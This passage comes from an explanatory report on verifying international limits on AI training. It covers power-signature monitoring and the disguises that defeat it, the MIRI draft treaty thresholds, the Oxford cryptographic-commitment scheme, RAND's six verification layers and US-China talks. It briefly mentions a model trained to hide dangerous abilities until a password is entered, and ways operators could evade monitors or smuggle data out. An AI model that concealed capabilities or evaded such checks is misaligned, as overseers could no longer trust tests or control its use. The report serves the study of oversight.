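The method also depends on honest recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left one kind of permitted work out of the recordings, the monitor sounded an alarm almost constantly while that work ran, so inspectors would at least know that something was wrong. But when he mixed a little training into the recordings, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with work they knew to be training. They would also have to record permitted work on several days, because a signature from a single day flagged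 29% of the same work on other days. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, about 2,400 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and his disguises did not adapt to the monitor.

A single power meter for a whole building would be easier to install than thousands of sensors. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method for finding this rhythm in simulated data. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of those runs. The disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to get the same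 result. No one has yet tried the method on a real data center, where other machinery may have a similar rhythm.

### Training that consists mostly of inference

All these methods depend on a difference between training and inference, and newer training techniques reduce that difference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the successful ones. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take up most of the computing. Scher and Thiergart warned of a version of this problem in 2024, saying that developers might spend most of their computing on generating training data. Link limits would not stop this, because the data would leave the pods as ordinary text.

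The pods would still need updated weights from time to time, and these would have to arrive while the fast link was open. Inspectors could therefore slow the process by allowing only finished, approved models through. But they would then have to check the contents of each transfer, which requires some of the access that link limits were meant to avoid. Power monitoring could also miss this work. A chip that only generates attempts never updates the weights, so it lacks the feature that Gargiulo and Kulp found most revealing. Its power use may also match an approved signature, because generating attempts is inference.

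Training spread over many sites is less of a problem where inspectors have access, because a slow link restricts a pod whether the other pods it trains with are in the next room or another country.

### Falling thresholds and the draft treaty

A limit on operations also becomes less effective as developers learn to train good models with less computing. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A treaty that banned only runs above 10²⁶ would have allowed all of these models, including some that advanced the frontier.

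MIRI's team had already proposed a much lower limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty to stop the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the agreement. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Developers could continue training an existing model, but with no more than 10²³ additional operations. These limits are strict, because between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025.

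The draft's low limit makes verification harder. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, used efficiently, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A pod of 128 would therefore need only three months, without exchanging any data with other pods. Limiting the links between pods of this size could enforce a ban at 10²⁶ operations, which one pod would take 25 years to reach, but not the ban in the draft. Pods of 16 would raise the time to two years but make inference less efficient.

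Compute accounting would also have to become more exact. By the same figures, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours, which a data center with 10,000 H100s supplies in 28 hours. To rule out one such run in a year, the operator would have to account for 99.7% of its chip time, compared with 68% for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

Even the lower limit would not stay effective by itself. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, then in a little over four years 10²⁴ operations will achieve what once took 10²⁶. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI models more capable. Governments would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, because inspectors cannot learn about researchers' ideas from meters and cables.

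The draft does little to restrict the use of existing models. It said in August 2025 that these models were not obviously capable enough to greatly speed the creation of superintelligence, and that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. AI systems now do a growing share of the leading labs' research, so a treaty that checks only training would miss more of the danger than it would have then.

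### What operators and developers would have to do

Under the draft treaty, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared data center within 120 days. Chips in separate buildings would count as one group if they worked together over a network. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Operators would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and wait for permission.

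The operator would accept continuous monitoring inside the data center by inspectors, cameras, and meters for power, heat and network traffic. The operator would declare what the chips were doing, and might have to slow their links or limit their speed. If the inspectors could not get enough assurance, it would have to switch the chips off. This rule matters because Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress toward secure chips by November 2025 and still expected them to take two to five years. Military and intelligence sites could have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring. A company that rents out chips would also have to find out what its customers were running before declaring it.

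Developers would give up more secrets. Before a training run above 10²² operations, which 16 H100s can complete in about a week, a developer would have to show inspectors all its training code and data, along with an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. It would have to hand over copies of the model on request and stop training if the inspectors found worrying abilities or behavior. The draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of the building, but they would still learn how the developer trains its models.

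## How could AI work be checked without exposing code, weights or data?

Inspectors can learn little about what a developer is doing from link limits and power meters, while under MIRI's draft treaty they would see all its training code and data. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues look for an option between these two, in which computers check the real code, data and weights but no outsider reads them.

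The designs rest on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions, because a scheme that works under them should also work in easier conditions. The first is that developers can spread a training run over many small data centers at little cost, so the checks must cover small sites too. The second is that training methods may improve quickly. The third is that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and the fourth is that future treaties may have to regulate that work in detail.

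On these assumptions, they find that governments could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. A crash program for a few key data centers might take about a year, and a sturdier system covering more chips might take one to three years of intense work. These are rough estimates, and some of the equipment does not exist yet. Detailed rules on AI weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years, because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy counter it, and the owner could install a different model after the inspectors left.

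### One training run, step by step

The scheme depends on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string, c = H(x, r), where x is the data, r is a secret random number, and H is a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can see c without learning x. If the owner later reveals x and r, a checker can repeat the calculation. The result matches c only if the data is unchanged.

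Suppose a developer declares a training run. Both governments have already inspected its data center and a second, neutral one. The developer writes a training plan containing the training data, code, settings and starting weights. Equipment in the data center commits to the plan. As training proceeds, it also commits to intermediate versions of the model and sends each commitment, a short string, to the other government. The records stay with the developer.

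The developer then sends encrypted copies of the records to the neutral data center, where computers recalculate the commitments. If the strings match, the records come from the actual run and not an edited version. The other government supplies tests and may keep some questions secret so that the developer cannot prepare the model for them. Each side can review the program that runs the tests and reject it if it would reveal too much. Because the tests use the actual records, they can show what power readings cannot, such as whether the training data included weapons research.

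The computers can also repeat part of the run to confirm that the declared code and data produced the model. They start from a saved version of the model, train it on the next batch of data, and compare the result with the next saved version. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training, so they would check only selected stretches. At the end, both governments learn the verdict and the center deletes the records.

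If the checks come only after training, a developer could finish a banned model before anyone noticed. The governments could instead check the training plan first and keep the chips locked until it passed. They could also encrypt the finished model with two keys, one from each side, so that the developer cannot use it until the other government releases its key. This gives the developer a strong reason to cooperate, but it lets a rival government delay the use of a very expensive model.

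A similar method could cover the use of finished models. Checking every answer would take too much computing, so the other government would pick a random sample after the data center had committed to all its answers. If one answer in 100 broke the rules, a sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one. If only one in a million did, the chance would be about 0.05%. Sampling is therefore much better suited to rules about routine use, such as which models may run, than to rules against rare requests. Harack and colleagues warn that even a small amount of use might be enough to create a biological weapon.

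### Two ways to produce the commitments

Confidential computing uses features that Nvidia already builds into the H100 and later chips. The chip hides code and data even from the operator, and uses its secret key to sign a statement of which code it is running. Both governments can review the code beforehand, then use the signed statement to confirm that nobody has altered it.

Confidential computing could start soonest, but Nvidia did not design the H100's version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Someone who measures a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can also extract data from it, so inspectors who use power meters would have to accept less detailed readings.

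The other method puts new devices on the network. Each device copies the passing data to the developer's storage and sends only commitments to the other government. This works with older chips that lack confidential computing. Traffic inside a pod may be too heavy to record, so the devices would sit between pods and at the edge of the data center. Nobody had built such a system when the Oxford report appeared, and its cost was unknown.

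A data center could use both methods. If a cheating operator had a 20% chance of defeating one and a 5% chance of defeating the other, and the two failed independently, the chance of defeating both would be 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. An operator who found a way to tamper with hardware undetected, though, might defeat both at once.

### Why new devices should go outside the chip

Harack and colleagues are willing to use the features that chips already have but are wary of adding new ones. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. The only known ways to examine them all destroy the chip, and finding no problem in one chip does not prove that the next is identical. Foreign experts could watch the design and manufacture instead, but that would expose trade secrets, and the new chips would still take years to replace the old ones.

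A device outside the chip can be much simpler because it has one narrow job. An older factory could make it, perhaps with engineers from both countries taking part, and inspectors could examine the finished product. Harack and colleagues think governments might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months.

That looks optimistic for the network devices, which would have to keep up with an AI data center's traffic. Harack and colleagues leave open whether hardware simple enough to inspect would be fast enough. As a fallback, each government and a third party could supply its own device for the same cable, and an alarm would sound if the devices' commitments differed.

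### What people would still have to watch

Commitments are only as trustworthy as the hardware that makes them. Harack and colleagues assume that a capable government with free access to a machine may defeat any protection in it. Inspectors would therefore examine the equipment and cabling at the start, then return for random checks, after a challenge, and whenever the operator wanted to change something. Because AI chips fail often, inspectors might have to attend many repairs. Between visits, cameras, microphones and vibration sensors would monitor the equipment for tampering without recording what the chips compute.

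Inspectors would also have to make sure that no data left the building unnoticed. Even without a hidden transmitter, a developer could smuggle out information in the last digits of ordinary-looking numbers.

Armed forces would not want anyone to know where their chips were. Harack and colleagues suggest sealing inspected chips in a shipping container, though they call the idea speculative. The military could move the container anywhere while devices inside kept reporting. An enemy might still find it by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and timing when its sensors react.

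When automated tests give an unclear answer, a human assessor could study the records inside the neutral data center and report only whether they comply. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments read source code in tightly controlled rooms. But the center can't wipe an assessor's memory as it can a computer's, so assessors might have to accept a ban of several years on working for governments or AI companies, or even live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most cases.

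### Is the tested model the one in use?

Scher and Thiergart also wanted governments to be able to confirm that the model a company puts into use is the one that passed its safety tests. The Oxford scheme could do this with fingerprints, short strings that computers calculate from a model's weights. The neutral data center records the fingerprint of the model it tests. Equipment at the company's data center calculates the fingerprint of the model loaded there, and the two fingerprints match only if the models are identical. The agreement could ban models with unknown fingerprints. Since any update changes the fingerprint, the developer would have to submit each new version.

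A match does not show that the tests were any good. A developer could train a model to hide its dangerous abilities until someone enters a password. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether even skilled people with full access would catch this. One remedy is to keep models too small to pose a serious threat, but this raises the same difficulties as setting a compute limit.

A government could also use its tests to spy. For example, it might discover a weakness to exploit in war by testing whether a rival's military model recognizes a certain camouflage pattern. The rival can review the test program but not the secret questions, so neutral countries might have to examine the questions on its behalf.

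### Six layers instead of one scheme

Baker returned to the subject at the research organization RAND with *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on 18 expert interviews and proposed six layers of verification. Each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully built, and together they would cover one another's gaps.

| Layer | Gap it helps to cover | Its own main weakness |
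|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Outside devices give a less exact view of what chips do | Governments may not trust the suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | Many existing chips lack secure features | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Sensors such as power meters, combined with partial re-runs | Chips may do work that the operator never declared | The re-runs probably need a separate set of trusted computers |
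| Whistleblower programs | Devices reveal nothing about sites that have none | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Witnesses may not come forward unasked | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | A government may refuse to cooperate with the other layers | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

Half of these layers depend on people, whereas the Oxford report relies mainly on hardware. Harack and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers can reveal secret military projects, because a government can limit who knows, choose loyal staff or threaten their families. Baker and colleagues also say it is unclear how well these measures work, but they note that such programs need little new technology. They think states could probably evade the chip and device layers until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement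 signed soon would therefore have to rely mostly on people.

The six layers are not fully independent. Taps and sensors both fail if the operator can alter hardware unseen, and whistleblowing and interviews both work less well if staff are afraid. The design is also meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so smaller banned runs could escape it. MIRI's draft ban begins at 10²⁴ operations, and a run of that size needs only about a tenth of the chip time that 2,000 H100s supply in two months.

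### Where the checks could fail

Neither government would trust the other to certify the neutral data center, so each would use its own inspectors and sensors. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral host country, a rule that nothing enters or leaves without both sides' consent, and perhaps a right for either side to wipe the computers if someone attacks the building. A government that disputed a verdict could ask for another from a center in a different country.

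Security is a harder problem, because the center would hold secrets from several countries' best models. Harack and colleagues know of no public method that would reliably protect it from the most capable governments. Cutting its outside connections would help, but would also make the center harder for the two governments to monitor. The researchers are unsure whether anyone can build such a center, and both of their methods for producing commitments depend on it.

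The center would also need fast chips, which could have hidden flaws that no inspector can find. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a design in which neither side has to trust any of the digital equipment. It relies on repeating calculations, cross-checking the results and physically monitoring the equipment. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes the aim as making any cheating either very likely to be detected or too small to matter. Cross-checks would expose a machine that gave a false result, but not one that gave the right result while leaking data, so the machines would still need strict isolation.

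The same code can give slightly different numbers each time it runs on AI chips, which makes re-running harder to use as a check. Inspectors could tolerate small differences, which a cheat could exploit, or require exactly repeatable methods, which might slow training. Harack and colleagues call for urgent work on how large any slowdown would be. Baker and colleagues add that a developer might design code or data to fool a partial re-run, and they list detecting such tricks as an open problem.

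The most basic gap is work that never passes through the equipment. Inspectors can use commitments to check that records are genuine, but they need the chip registry, compute accounting and searches for secret sites to check that the records are complete. AI systems that use the internet are another problem, because they can exchange information with computers outside the scheme. Harack and colleagues say their approach cannot verify such work by itself.

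Zero-knowledge proofs might one day remove the need for a neutral data center. Such a proof shows that a calculation followed the rules and reveals nothing else, but producing one currently takes an enormous amount of extra computing. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that limits on training compute still depend on developers' own reports, because no technical method for verifying training exists.

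### The first prototypes

Engineers have started to build parts of these systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the hardware engineering company Amodo, describes two pilots. Amodo is combining network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, has put monitoring instruments on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the instruments. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes.

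Amodo gives no detection rates or costs for either pilot. The power-monitoring trials produced detection rates, but only on single chips. The field is still small. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that just over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to compare ways of checking AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights.

### What might the United States and China accept?

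Talks between the United States and China on AI grew out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. After another summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the two countries agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control", and neither phrase commits either country to inspections.

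Chinese and Western researchers published a more specific paper that month, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They want to turn broad goals into narrow, checkable claims, and discuss three complementary approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The Oxford scheme has elements of all three, since it needs inspectors, commitments and a jointly built data center. Shih and colleagues consider how the US and China could develop verification tools that both trust, and call for more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. They do not say that any arrangement is ready for both countries to accept.

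Other writers in both countries favor similar steps. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the US government to use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

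Joint research therefore looks like the easiest step for both governments to accept. It would not open any working data center to foreigners, and each country would trust the devices more if its own engineers had helped design them. American and Soviet teams worked together on nuclear verification in the same way. Inspections of the leading data centers would be much harder to agree on.

### What operators and developers would have to do

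Operators would install the network devices or turn on confidential computing, in addition to accepting the inspections and cameras that other checks already require. They would need supervision to replace a failed chip, and might have to leave a few feet of space around each pod to make eavesdropping harder. Governments would need to keep AI data centers away from weapons sites so that inspectors, who would learn little from seeing a rack of chips, don't also see secret weapons.

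Developers would write a complete training plan before each run and store the data, code and intermediate versions of the model for as long as the other government could demand a check. They might have to use training methods that give repeatable results, send encrypted records abroad and wait for a verdict before using a new model. They would have to submit updated versions for testing. Under the six-layer design, they would have to let employees report violations without punishment. In return, their code and weights would normally pass only through computers that both governments had checked, and foreign inspectors would not read them.
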